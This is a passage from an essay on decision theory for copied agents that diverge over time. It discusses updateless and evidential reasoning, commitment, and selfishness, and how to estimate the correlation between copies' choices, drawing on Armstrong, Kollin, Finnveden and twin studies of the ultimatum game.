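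On this account, being updateless amounts to still caring about copies that have seen different things, while a selfish agent in the usual sense cares only about copies that have seen what it has. Christiano is less confident of this part of his argument than of the part about double counting, but it explains why Friday's verdict can differ from Monday's without any mistake in reasoning. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, one might expect plans and later choices to agree if an agent's desires about the world as a whole stay the same, it updates in the standard way, and it knows it will choose rationally. A selfish copy's desires, however, are about its own place in the world. On Monday, "money for me" could mean money for either successor, but by Friday it means money for the one in the blue hat.

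Both copies could do better by committing to value each other's welfare, as any two agents could in principle. Christiano points out that copies are unusually well placed to do this, because they begin as the same agent and it is clear what a fair agreement would be. The commitment helps only if the original's way of deciding also lasts until Friday. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when agents keep their properties over time and sketches basic results for several versions of UDT.

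In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni doubts that rationality requires such continuity. The paper draws on time-slice rationality, an idea Hedden developed in 2015, which holds that a person at different times is not in principle a single decision-maker. If so, a copy has no reason to cooperate just because the original would have wanted it to. The objection is especially strong after copying, when there are two agents who will never share a life again. It doesn't apply to a copy that still cares about its twin on Friday, since that copy can cooperate for its own present reasons.

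## When the shared policy fails to restore cooperation

A shared policy restores cooperation only if both copies follow it on Friday. An updateless agent does this by design. An agent that starts with another theory has to adopt the policy at some point, and it may have a reason to adopt it on some days but not others.

### Adopting the policy too late

Soares and Fallenstein showed that a CDT agent would choose to rewrite itself to cooperate before it is copied, but not afterward. In Carlsmith's game, a rewrite on Sunday would raise each successor's winnings from $1,000 to $1,000,000, so the original would pay up to $999,000 per successor for it. On Tuesday, a copy's rewrite affects only its own button, so the copy would refuse unless it were paid more than $1,000, even though it wants the same thing on both days.

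If a CDT agent could choose its own successor, it would choose a theory sometimes called Son-of-CDT. This successor takes account of its links to copies and predictions made after the rewrite, but ignores its links to earlier ones. Suppose the copy in the blue hat rewrites itself this way on Tuesday, and the authorities copy it again on Wednesday. On Friday, it would cooperate with its Wednesday twin and defect against the copy in the red hat, even if its choice were equally good evidence of what each would do.

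Soares and Fallenstein describe how someone could exploit this. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI agent, and could release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent paid the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent would pay, and studies the code to find out. Before the researcher decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would never pay. If the researcher concludes from the code that the agent would take this chance, the researcher doesn't release the virus. But a CDT agent declines, because the researcher is studying an older version of it, whose behaviour the rewrite can't affect. If it is sure that the virus will be released, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite, since refusing the demand would cost it $50 million more than paying.

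Choosing whole policies doesn't solve this problem on its own. Soares and Fallenstein find that an updateless version of CDT would still pay the researcher. A selfish copy must also treat its twin's policy as changing with its own. If it does, it can still accept the rewrite on Tuesday, because it expects its twin to consider the same rewrite and reach the same conclusion.

That expectation weakens as the copies drift apart, so an evidential reasoner also has a deadline for committing, though a later one. In the earlier example, the copies acquire one new difference every waking hour, and each difference has a 1% chance of breaking the link. On Monday night, after 16 differences, C is still about 0.85, so a copy that commits then to cooperating in the survival game has good evidence that its twin is doing the same. By Friday afternoon, C will have fallen below 0.5, and a copy that has waited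 until then will defect. A copy that expects to drift should therefore commit early and in a way it can't undo, because by Friday it may regret the commitment.

### Copies that care only about themselves

A commitment made before the copying may not last either. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, assumes that an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Selfish copies fall under the second exception. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists from different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong" but want different things.

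The choice that exact copies make depends on how they value one another. In one of Armstrong's examples, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and creates one agent if it lands heads, or two identical agents in identical rooms if it lands tails. The experimenter then offers to sell every agent, for £*x*, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The agents know that any two of them will make the same choice. If they buy, one agent loses £*x* after heads, and two agents gain £(1 − *x*) each after tails.

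| What the agent values | Expected value of buying | Highest price it will pay |
|---|---|---|
| The total winnings of all the agents | 1 − 1.5*x* | 67p |
| The average winnings per agent | 0.5 − *x* | 50p |
| Its own winnings, and nothing in a world where it doesn't exist | 0.5 − 0.75*x* | 67p |
| Its own winnings, or those of the identical agent that exists in its place | 0.5 − *x* | 50p |

The last two agents are both selfish, but they define the self differently and so pay different prices. Armstrong concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because an agent that could redefine it would have a motive to do so. To reach any verdict for selfish agents, he needs a further principle, that agents should choose alike in any two situations that offer the same possible combinations of choices and the same payoffs. He accepts that a causal decision theorist could reject this principle,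 and suggests thinking of it as a deal that every selfish agent would want all the others to keep.

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends this approach to agents that aren't identical. He defines a *linking* as a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents can make, such as "we will both choose the same act". A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that expect to choose alike will both cooperate, so they do choose alike. If they expect to choose differently, both will defect, which makes their expectation false. An agent that follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then chooses the best act given that linking.

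Under Armstrong's theory, selfish copies in Game 1 can believe that they will choose alike. A then compares +1 with 0, B compares +7 with 0, and both cooperate. In Game 2, they cannot consistently believe this, because A would compare −6 with 0 and defect, while B would compare +9 with 0 and cooperate. The original's shared policy called for cooperation in both asymmetric games, but the copies can link their decisions this way only in Game 1.

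Small differences between agents needn't destroy a linking. Suppose each agent offered a coupon has an independent 50% chance of liking its colour enough to value it at 5p more, and all want the money for a common cause. They can still adopt the linking that they will choose alike when the price is below about 67p or above about 72p. At prices in between, assuming they agree could lead one to buy and another to refuse. Diverged copies could similarly rely on their link only where their differences wouldn't change the result.

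Armstrong doesn't work out what to do when a linking is only likely, as it usually is for copies that have diverged, or how agents in unequal positions should divide their gains. He does explain why copies are a special case, using an imagined mystical brand that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with every other bearer. A CDT agent would see no reason to accept the brand, but if two agents had a common ancestor, that ancestor would want both of them to accept it. Copies do have a common ancestor, but a selfish copy may no longer care what that ancestor wanted.

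Dai considers how an agent comes to be selfish in the first place. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, he describes three possible designs:

- The agent values certain perceptions, such as its own pleasure.
- The agent has a fixed goal that includes a detailed description of itself, written when it was created.
- The agent starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

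A comment under Dai's post applies the first design to a choice much like the one with Christiano's button. Before being copied, an egoist would want one copy to give up a unit of pleasure so that the other gains two, but that copy will refuse. The egoist would therefore want to become a different kind of agent before it is copied.

Under the second design, by contrast, each copy would care about both, because a description of the original written before Monday fits both equally well. Under the third design, each copy stops caring about its twin as soon as it sees the colour of its own hat, even though the hats may have no effect on how either copy reasons and so may leave C close to 1.

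Dai notes that agents with the first or third design aren't stable, because they would want to change themselves if they could. An agent with the third design would freeze its values as they stood. A human might instead regard the narrowing of concern as a mistake and rewind it. If the original froze its values just before the copying, both copies would go on caring about each other, but a copy that freezes its values on Friday will care only about itself. Rewinding would bring back its concern for its twin, though an agent that rewinds to before its first observation isn't selfish at all. Dai doesn't say whether freezing or rewinding is right, and also considers keeping a decision theory that counts as irrational.

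Some people also defend updateless choice as loyalty to one's past self. A copy in A's position in Game 2 can admit that cooperating will cost it 8 and that nothing it does will affect B's choice. It cooperates anyway, because on Monday it would have been good to commit to cooperating. People sometimes keep promises for similar reasons. This account doesn't require the copy to believe that it controls its twin, or that accepting the loss is rational in the ordinary sense. But it gives the copy no reason to cooperate if the copy feels no such loyalty.

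DiGiovanni thinks the earlier self is to blame if it failed to bind the later one. DiGiovanni also considers the reply that the policy is best even from the later self's point of view, and answers that it is best only according to beliefs that left uncertain something the later self now knows. In Game 2, for example, A knows that it is A. Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents that choose policies do better than agents that respond to their observations, whenever the two approaches differ. That is true on average across A's position and B's, but A gets only the result for its own position.

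### Different approximations of the same theory

Two copies may both accept updateless decision theory and still carry it out differently. Kollin argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that this difference is enough for one version of the theory to recommend defecting.

An agent using the causal version considers what would happen if it set its procedure's output, as in FDT. An agent using the conditional version treats that output as evidence, as EDT treats an act. The two versions agree for exact copies.

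But no real agent can compute everything the ideal theory recommends. It might estimate expected utilities from random samples, or use rules of thumb when a problem is too large to plan through. Kollin supposes that each agent does what the ideal theory recommends with some probability, which depends on factors like its computing power. Two agents that approximate the theory differently run different procedures, and setting the output of one doesn't change the output of the other. A selfish agent that uses the causal version therefore concludes that defecting is better whatever the other agent does.

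Both outputs still depend on what the ideal theory recommends, so each is evidence about the other. An agent that uses the conditional version takes this evidence into account and cooperates if it is strong enough.

The earlier model of a shared default also applies here, with the ideal recommendation replacing the default. If each copy follows the recommendation 90% of the time and considers both recommendations equally likely, then C is 0.64. The conditional version cooperates in the survival game, and the causal version defects. Kollin assumes that nothing screens off the choice. Knowing the recommendation in advance would screen it off.

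Kollin compares the causal version to a CDT agent that regards an exact physical duplicate as itself. This agent could cooperate with its duplicate, but a slight difference in the colour of their rooms would make them two separate agents and end the cooperation. The causal version tolerates more differences, because two agents can run the same algorithm in rooms of different colours, but it still requires the algorithms to match exactly. Kollin notes that *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper defending FDT, treats a close approximation as good enough without explaining why.

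Kollin argues that the chance of two agents using exactly the same approximation is too small to matter, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory. This is a good argument for agents built by different people, but a weaker one for copies, which begin the week with the same approximation. In Carlsmith's game, the causal version requires only a 0.1% chance that they still share it on Friday. Copies could diverge by drawing different random samples or picking up different rules of thumb, but after an uneventful week, a copy could reasonably put the chance far above 0.1%. The survival game requires more than 50%, which is much harder to justify.

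A second reply is that the prisoner's dilemma is simple enough for both agents to solve exactly, even if they approximate the theory elsewhere. Kollin responds that they would then have to agree on which problems to solve exactly, because if they disagreed about even one, they would be running different procedures.

This response treats an agent's whole decision theory as a single table, so a difference in any entry makes it a different theory. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent considers only its decision function's output on its particular inputs. If two copies solve the prisoner's dilemma by the same calculation, it is hard to see why it should matter that they would approximate a chess problem differently.

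In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares makes a related distinction between himself and the algorithm he follows. He says that when a predictor has studied the algorithm, the algorithm controls the prediction but he doesn't, because he is a longer calculation that includes all his later experiences. A copy at the end of its week is also a longer calculation than the part it shares with its twin. The causal version can still recommend cooperation if that shared part alone determines the choice.

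Kollin considers several ways to repair the causal version. One is that agents might settle on an obvious common method of approximating the theory. But a rough similarity would help only the conditional version, and an agent with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to match a weaker one. Another is that one agent's procedure could take the other's output and add some noise, so that the other's output affects its own. Copies aren't normally related in this way, because each derives from the original, not from the other.

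Another repair, which Kollin credits to Finnveden, relies on both approximations depending on the ideal theory. Each agent imagines that it *is* the ideal theory, so that its output partly determines what the other does. Kollin thinks this fails when both agents try it. Each pictures itself as an ideal agent facing an approximator that mistakenly believes it is ideal too. Each expects the other to cooperate because of this mistake, so both defect to take advantage of it.

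The conditional version can fail as well. An agent with little computing power may overlook the correlation or misjudge it. Kollin suggests that CDT can serve as an approximation of EDT that needs less computation, since tracing an act's effects is easier than working out everything correlated with it. A weak agent trying to follow the conditional version might then reason causally and defect. Agents that start from a few simple principles and refine them separately may also end up less correlated than agents that work from a common ideal.

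Kollin argues only that someone who wants agents following an updateless theory to cooperate reliably with similar opponents should prefer the conditional version, other things being equal. Kollin doesn't claim that this version is better in every problem, and doubts that any neutral test could rank the two. The argument applies mainly to selfish agents, since copies that care equally about each other have reason to cooperate in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma under either version.

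### What it costs to find the policy

Agents have to approximate because the number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose an agent chooses one of two acts at each step and makes one of two observations between steps. A policy must specify an act for every sequence of observations. With three steps, there is one situation before any observation, two after the first and four after the second, which makes seven situations and 2⁷ = 128 policies.

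| Steps | Situations | Policies | Time to check them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | under a millionth of a second |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | under a thousandth of a second |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 2 seconds |
| 6 | 63 | about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 292 years |

Each extra step squares the number of policies and then doubles it. If a copy makes one of two observations in each waking hour from Monday to Thursday, it could have any of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different memories by Friday. The number of policies for Friday's button alone has more than five billion billion digits.

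Most problems don't require such a search. If what happens in one situation doesn't depend on what the agent would do in another, the agent can work backwards from the last step and choose the best act in each situation separately. With five steps, it then has to evaluate only 62 acts.

The prisoner's dilemma allows a similar shortcut when the copies care equally about each other, because whatever a copy remembers, it only has to compare what the other would gain from its gift with what it would give up. The full calculation is needed again when the best act for one copy depends on what the other would do, as in Dai's letter problem. Someone could even design a game that rewards the copies only for following one particular policy out of all the possible ones, and no general shortcut would find that policy.

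The original can avoid most of this problem by choosing a simple policy that is good enough. "Cooperate whenever your twin gains more than you lose" fits on one line, and both copies can follow it exactly. This leaves them little room to approximate it differently, which removes much of the difficulty that Kollin describes. But the copies give up whatever they could have gained from a more elaborate policy.

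### How far back the standpoint should lie

A policy chosen from an earlier standpoint has to cover more possible histories. Moving the standpoint can also change whose interests count. If the authorities copy the copy in the blue hat again on Wednesday, there are three agents by Friday, Blue 1, Blue 2 and Red. Suppose Blue 1 can give up 3 so that Red gets 4. On Monday, an original that cared equally about all three would have wanted Blue 1 to do this, so Blue 1 cooperates under a policy chosen from that standpoint. On Wednesday, a selfish Blue would have cared only about its own two successors. Under a policy chosen then, Blue 1 refuses Red but would make the same gift to Blue 2.

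A much earlier standpoint would include more agents. If Blue 1 reasons from a point before the original had observed anything about itself, it has no more reason to favour Red than to favour a stranger. Monday is a natural stopping point for a selfish agent because on that day the original's concern for its own future covered both copies and nobody else.

The original's knowledge on Monday is a less natural cutoff, because the original may not have known that its copies would play a game at all. To choose a policy for Game 2, a copy has to imagine someone who knows the terms of the game but not which copy they will become. If the authorities announced the terms after handing out the hats, nobody was ever in that position. The copy then has to construct it by combining what the original cared about on Monday with some of what the copy knows on Friday, and it needs a way to decide which knowledge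 to include.

A copy can still use what it has learned about the payoffs, because a policy can be to cooperate only if the copy finds out that the gift is worth more than it costs. But the choice of policy still depends on how likely the original considered each possibility. If the original was certain of something false, the best policy by its beliefs gives no weight to the case in which it was wrong, whatever the copies discover during the week.

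A copy can also set aside too much of what it knows. Kollin considers agents that choose a policy without considering which of them has more computing power. This might restore the symmetry between them, but the stronger agent might then have to leave some of its power unused or ignore its best estimates. Kollin adds that this approach makes sense only if each agent thinks it could have been in the other's position. Copies can meet that condition more easily than most agents, since on Monday the original could expect to become either one, but the stronger copy could still lose accuracy.

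Even if the copies agree on Monday as the standpoint, they may disagree about how much each successor should count. Suppose Red can also give up 3 so that Blue 1 gets 4. If the original counted its three successors equally, Red should cooperate. But a selfish original might have given itself a 1/2 chance of becoming Red and a 1/4 chance each of becoming Blue 1 or Blue 2, because Blue's half was due to split again on Wednesday. Red's loss then counts for 1.5 and Blue 1's gain for 1, so Red should keep its money. Blue 1 should give to Red under either weighting.

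## Estimating how alike two diverged copies still are

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an updateless copy that weighs both successors equally can decide without knowing C, the strength of the remaining link between the copies. A selfish evidential reasoner needs C to decide, so it has to estimate it.

### The imperfect copying machine

In an online discussion called *how counterfactual are logical counterfactuals*, people asked whether twins must be functionally identical for cooperation to make sense, or whether they can be a little different. One participant suggested putting the difference into numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the twin cooperates if the player does, and *q* the probability that the twin defects if the player does. The payoffs then determine the best choice. In these terms,

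C = *p* − (1 − *q*) = *p* + *q* − 1.

Another participant replied that this skips the hard part, because the player's choice doesn't cause the twin's. They gave the example of a machine that copies a person but deletes a random 0.001% of the copy's neurons, and asked how the person, knowing that they are the original, would calculate *p* and *q*, even in principle.

In a human brain, 0.001% of the neurons is roughly 860,000, and nobody can predict whether losing them would change this choice. Still, as another participant in the discussion observed, two agents can choose differently without logical contradiction. Supposing that they do is therefore unlike supposing that π is 3, and an evidential reasoner can give "I cooperate and my copy defects" an ordinary probability.

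If someone could simulate brains, they could also estimate that probability by experiment. They would run one intact simulation of the person and 1,000 with different random deletions, all facing the same game. Suppose 30 of the damaged simulations choose differently from the intact one. If damage is equally likely to reverse either choice, *p* and *q* are both 0.97, and C is 0.94. If damage instead makes 10% of cooperators defect but only 2% of defectors cooperate, *p* is 0.90, *q* is 0.98 and C is 0.88. The experimenter would need to test more than one person to measure both rates, because each person's intact simulation either cooperates or defects.

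### Which parts of the decision have changed

A copy that can't run experiments can still consider how it makes decisions. A commenter on Christiano's survival game listed several parts of this process: instincts and drives, habits learned from experience, conclusions from explicit reasoning, and predictions about the other player, including what that player predicts in turn. The commenter wanted players to look for small changes to these parts that would lead both to a better outcome. A copy can use the same list to ask which parts its experiences since the split have affected.

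The probabilities below are guesses of the kind a copy might make.

| Part of the decision | What might change it | Chance that it still matches the twin's | Chance that it determines the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives | An injury or a copying error | 99% | 10% |
| Learned habits | Falling for a fraud | 95% | 30% |
| Explicit reasoning | Reading a defence of CDT | 90% | 40% |
| Predictions about the twin | Seeing a light that shows the twin has chosen | 80% | 20% |

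Suppose one part determines the choice, and the copies choose alike if that part still matches and independently if it doesn't. C is then the weighted average of the third column, about 0.90. If the choice depends on all four parts, and each may change independently of the others, C is the product of the four chances, about 0.68.

A copy can use the list to decide where to look, but the list doesn't include the numbers or a rule for combining the parts. The copy may also be wrong about itself, for example by believing it is reasoning from principles when it is following a habit.

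Christiano distinguishes between decisions that are linked because the players use similar procedures and decisions that are linked because the players predict each other. A commenter doubted that the distinction was clear, since people may have evolved to be kind because their ancestors kept meeting kind people, which is already a sort of prediction. Christiano answered that the distinction is real and important. It matters for copies because the two links can weaken separately. A copy may still reason exactly like its twin after its information about what the twin knows has gone out of date.

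### Changing one input at a time

If the copies are programs, an experimenter can measure which differences matter. The experimenter runs the program many times from the original's saved state up to Friday's choice, changing one input each time, and records which changes reverse the choice.

Suppose the experimenter tries 50 differences and only three affect a copy's choice. A copy can then ignore the other 47. If each copy has a 5% chance of having met each of the three, and meeting one or more of them reverses its choice, then each copy has a 14.3% chance of departing from the original's default. The earlier formula for a shared default gives a C of 0.51, just enough for the survival game. If five of the 50 differences had mattered, C would be 0.30.

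These results cover differences one at a time. Some differences may matter only in combination, but fifty differences can be combined in about a million billion ways, too many for any experimenter to check.

The results also depend on which inputs the experimenter tries. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) measure the difference between two agents by averaging the distance between their outputs on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, then adding random noise. If that distribution consists mostly of questions about holidays, two agents can get a low difference score and still differ completely in how they treat a prisoner's dilemma.

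In the model, each agent sees only this kind of score before it acts. In a simple example, an agent cooperates if the score is no higher than a threshold set by its designer, and the score is the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one designer lowers their agent's threshold to 0.9, that agent defects 20% of the time, which raises its average payoff by 0.2. But the other agent then defects 10% of the time because the score is higher, which lowers the first agent's average payoff by 0.3.

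Even a designer who follows causal decision theory (CDT) would not change the threshold, because doing so would change the score the other agent sees. Diverged copies in separate rooms see no such score, so they still need to estimate C. A low score wouldn't give them that estimate, because two unrelated CDT agents would also get a low score.

### Comparing pairs from many originals

The most direct way to estimate C is to copy many different originals, let each pair diverge for a week, and record what both members do. The invented results below cover 200 pairs from each of two populations. About half the agents cooperate in the mixed population, and nearly all do in the cooperative population.

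| | Mixed population | Cooperative population |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 80 | 160 |
| Only copy A cooperates | 20 | 18 |
| Only copy B cooperates | 20 | 18 |
| Both defect | 80 | 4 |
| Agreement rate | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| B's cooperation rate when A cooperates | 80/100 = 0.80 | 160/178 = 0.90 |
| B's cooperation rate when A defects | 20/100 = 0.20 | 18/22 = 0.82 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Standard error of C | 0.06 | 0.09 |

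The cooperative pairs agree slightly more often, but their C is far lower. In that population, each copy cooperates 89% of the time, so two unrelated copies would already agree in 80.4% of cases. In the mixed population, unrelated copies would agree only half the time. When both copies cooperate at the same rate, as they do here, C measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the pairs achieve:

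C = (agreement rate − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

For the cooperative population, this is (0.82 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804), or about 0.08.

The standard error is roughly how much the estimate would vary between samples of this size. It is larger for the cooperative population because copy A defected in only 22 pairs. If two more of the B copies in those pairs had defected, C would have been 0.17.

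An estimate of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.09 is precise enough for the survival game, since C is almost certainly below 0.5. It is not precise enough to show whether C is above the 0.001 needed in Carlsmith's game. When the link is weak, the standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of pairs, so distinguishing a C of 0.002 from 0.001 would take about four million pairs. But an evidential reasoner doesn't need that much certainty, because it acts on its best estimate. If it has no reason to suspect a negative link, it will cooperate in Carlsmith's game, and at a C of 0.08 it expects to gain about $80,000.

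A copy also has to decide which population it belongs to. Suppose the mixed population contained 100 habitual cooperators and 100 habitual defectors, and their pairs divided like this:

| | Cooperators' pairs | Defectors' pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 79 | 1 |
| Only copy A cooperates | 10 | 10 |
| Only copy B cooperates | 10 | 10 |
| Both defect | 1 | 79 |
| C | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The columns add up to the mixed population's results, but within each group C is close to zero. A copy that knows what kind of agent its original was should therefore use its own group's figure instead of 0.60. Ideally, the experimenter would sample only originals that the copy couldn't tell apart from its own, put their copies through similar weeks, and offer them the same stakes. Such originals become harder to find as the copy learns more about itself.

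Someone who has only an agreement rate can easily overestimate C. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) give language models similarity scores based on their answers to test questions, and these scores are usually plain agreement rates. An agent that learns it is 80% similar to another player still has to guess what the other does in the remaining 20% of cases. C is 0.8 if the other player chooses independently in those cases, but only 0.6 if it does the opposite. If the score is an agreement rate from a population as cooperative as the one above, C may be close to zero. Kundu and colleagues add that a score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence about how the other player will act in the game.

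### Why repeated runs of one program don't reveal C

Copying hundreds of originals takes a lot of resources, so an experimenter might instead run the program that both copies started from 400 times and group the runs into 200 pairs. Suppose random events during the runs lead it to cooperate in 90% of them. If those events are independent across runs, the expected results are 162 pairs in which both cooperate, 36 in which one does and 2 in which neither does. The agreement rate is 0.82, the same as in the cooperative population. But B cooperates 90% of the time whatever A does, so C is zero.

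It would also be zero for any other cooperation rate. Every run starts from the same program, so one run's result isn't evidence about which program the other has. The experiment measures the program's cooperation rate, but C depends on a copy being unsure of that rate.

Jonathan Richens, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a similar point about two deterministic programs at opposite ends of the universe. If each program always gives the same output, the probability of both outputs together is 1, which is also the product of their separate probabilities, so the outputs show no statistical correlation however often the programs run. To be correlated, the outputs must vary, and the programs must share a source of randomness. Richens imagines tossing a coin many times, storing the results in both programs' memories, and having each program read them out. Their outputs then match because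 both came from the same tosses.

For copies, the original's state on Monday is like that stored record. The record stays fixed across repeated runs of one program but can vary across pairs from different originals. The correlation Richens describes concerns frequencies, but a deterministic copy that hasn't yet decided can still assign C a value of 1.

Letting a single pair of copies play 200 games doesn't solve the problem either. If both gradually become less trusting, they will cooperate together in early games and defect together in later ones, even if nothing else they share affects their choices in any game. Richens similarly warns against treating a program's successive outputs as independent samples.

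Testing the program can also destroy the link that the experimenter hoped to measure. For example, in the shared-default model with a 10% chance of departure, a copy might see that the program cooperated in every test run, each of which had the same chance of departure.

| Test runs seen | Confidence that the default is to cooperate | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.08 |
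| 3 | 99.86% | 0.010 |
| 4 | 99.98% | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 99.998% | 0.0001 |

One test run is enough to end cooperation in the survival game, and five are enough in Carlsmith's. Once a copy has seen the tests, its own choice gives it little further evidence about what the other copy will do, as with the log of the original's earlier games. On average, C falls from 0.64 to 0.39 after one run and 0.18 after two. Conflicting results cancel out, so C returns to 0.64 if a copy sees one run cooperate and another defect.

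The experimenter can avoid this by keeping the choice secret. Suppose a copy considers both acts equally likely, and thinks there is a 50% chance that hat colour has no effect and a 50% chance that it makes the copies' choices independent. C is then 0.5. The experimenter runs the program once in each hat and reveals only whether the program made the same choice both times, so the copy learns a great deal about the link but not what either copy will do. There is a 75% chance that the choices matched, in which case C becomes 1, and a 25% chance that they didn't, in which case C becomes −1. The expected value of C is still 0.5.

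### Whether a copy would want the evidence

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden asks when an evidential reasoner would give something up to learn how strong the link between agents' decisions is. He assumes that these decisions are linked only because the agents may be following similar algorithms, and that no agent can observe or predict what another does.

In one of his examples, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, so the threshold is 1/3. Each can also pay to press a button that reveals whether C is 0.5 or 0.1. If one of them does this and acts on the result, that is evidence that the other does too. The table shows Alice's expected gain, before subtracting the price of pressing the button, under three assumptions about the probability that C is 0.5.

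| Chance that C is 0.5 | Always sending | Sending only if C is 0.5 | Most the evidence is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$0.46 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| 50% | −$0.10 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 80% | $0.26 | $0.40 | $0.14 |

Alice will buy the evidence if it is cheap enough and could change her decision. If the possible values were 0.5 and 0.4, both would be above the threshold, so she would have no reason to buy it.

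This works because the evidence doesn't lower C on average. Let *x* and *y* be an agent's two acts, *x′* the other agent's cooperating, and *e* the result of a test. The average value of C after the test is

Σ P(*e*) × [P(*x′* | *x*, *e*) − P(*x′* | *y*, *e*)].

If the agent's own act doesn't affect how likely each result is, then P(*e*) equals both P(*e* | *x*) and P(*e* | *y*). The sum is then P(*x′* | *x*) − P(*x′* | *y*), which is the value of C before the test.

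The secret hat test meets this condition, because the chance of the same choice in both hats is 75% whichever act the copy takes. Seeing a test run of the program does not meet it. In the shared-default example, a copy should expect the test run to have cooperated with probability 82% if the copy itself cooperates, but only 18% if it defects. Finnveden's assumption excludes this kind of evidence. He also warns an agent against using its own decision to estimate how much influence others have over it. Once the decision is fixed, nobody else's act can change its probability, so their influence always appears to be zero.

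A selfish evidential reasoner may even want to avoid a free test. Suppose a copy in the survival game has a C of 0.64 and can look at one test run, and its twin will look if and only if the copy does. If neither looks, the copy cooperates and faces a 1.36% risk of death, because its twin has an 18% chance of defecting. If both look, C falls to 0.39, both defect, and each faces a 2% risk, so the copy does better not to look. Finnveden mentions that an agent may also want to avoid information because it could learn too much about its bargaining position, as A does in Game 2 when it learns its role.

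A copy that can commit its later self on Tuesday would want its Friday self to find out whether the copies were linked on Tuesday, rather than whether they are still linked on Friday. The reasoning is the same as in an example of Finnveden's, where Alice and Bob each choose a successor to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Alice could choose a successor that would be strongly linked to a similar one chosen by Bob, but she believes that her choice is no evidence about which successor Bob will choose or what it will do. She therefore chooses one that always defects, since cooperating would only lower her payoff.

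Finnveden imagines a case where influence runs in only one direction. Three agents can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks she has a 50% chance of complete influence over Bob and a 50% chance of none. Bob thinks the same about Carol, and Carol about Alice. Alice gains only if Bob sends her money, so she wants Bob to help the person who can influence him. She should therefore do the same and help Carol. She can pay $0.10 to check one of the links before deciding.

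| Alice's policy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Send to Carol without checking anything | $0.50 |
| Check whether she influences Bob, and send to Carol if she does | $0.15 |
| Check whether Carol influences her, and send to Carol if she does | $0.90 |

If Alice pays only when she influences Bob, Bob is likely to apply the same test to Carol, and he may refuse to pay if he finds he can't influence her. If Alice instead checks whether Carol influences her, Bob's corresponding policy is to pay when Alice influences him, the only case where her choice could have affected his. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says it still puzzles him. For two copies with the same beliefs and opportunities, both checks give the same result, because each copy influences the other equally.

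Evidence about C can be an ordinary fact, such as which algorithm the other agent uses. But Finnveden also considers an agent that has all the facts it will get about both algorithms and still doesn't know what probabilities to assign. It might want to know what it would conclude after more reflection. The owner of the imperfect copying machine could be in this position even with a complete map of both brains. Finnveden warns that treating this kind of uncertainty as ordinary evidence leads to unsolved problems, because standard probability theory assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

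## Measurements on identical twins and on language models

Nobody can estimate C by copying people and comparing each pair, but identical twins are nearly copies because each pair began as a single embryo. Anyone can run exact copies of a language model, though all the copies come from one original.

### Twins who play against strangers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. *Heritability of ultimatum game responder behavior* (Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues, 2007) compared the lowest offers that twins would accept. According to National Geographic's *Genes affect our likelihood to punish unfair play*, each twin played both roles with random partners, not with the other twin. National Geographic reports a sample of 329 pairs, while Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes* reports 324.

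The lowest offers twins would accept had a correlation of 0.39 within identical pairs and −0.04 within fraternal pairs. One twin's answer therefore accounts for about 15% of the variation in the other's among identical twins (0.39²) and almost none among fraternal twins.

Wallace and colleagues attributed 42% of the variation to genes and none to the environment that twins share, though their data allowed up to 21% for the latter. The rest comes from experiences that the twins don't share and from chance variation in how people answer. Estimates like these rely on identical twins sharing all their genes and fraternal twins sharing about half of those that vary between people. If the effects of genes simply add up, fraternal twins should be at least half as alike as identical twins. The fraternal twins' correlation of −0.04 is lower than that, perhaps by chance, so the model doesn't fit perfectly.

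The original's state on Monday corresponds to the genes that identical twins share, and the copies' divergence corresponds to the twins' unshared experience. Carlsmith's copies should be far more alike than twins, though, because they share every memory up to Monday and then spend a week apart, whereas twins separate before they have any memories.

Later studies of fairness found similar patterns. In *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis* (2024), twins responded to offers from human and computer proposers. The researchers estimated what each twin considered fair and how quickly this changed with experience.

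| Trait | Correlation, identical twins | Correlation, fraternal twins | Share attributed to genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable offer (Wallace and colleagues) | 0.39 | −0.04 | 42% |
| Initial idea of a fair offer | 0.62 | 0.22 | 41% |
| Speed of adjusting to human proposers | 0.57 | 0.34 | 36% |
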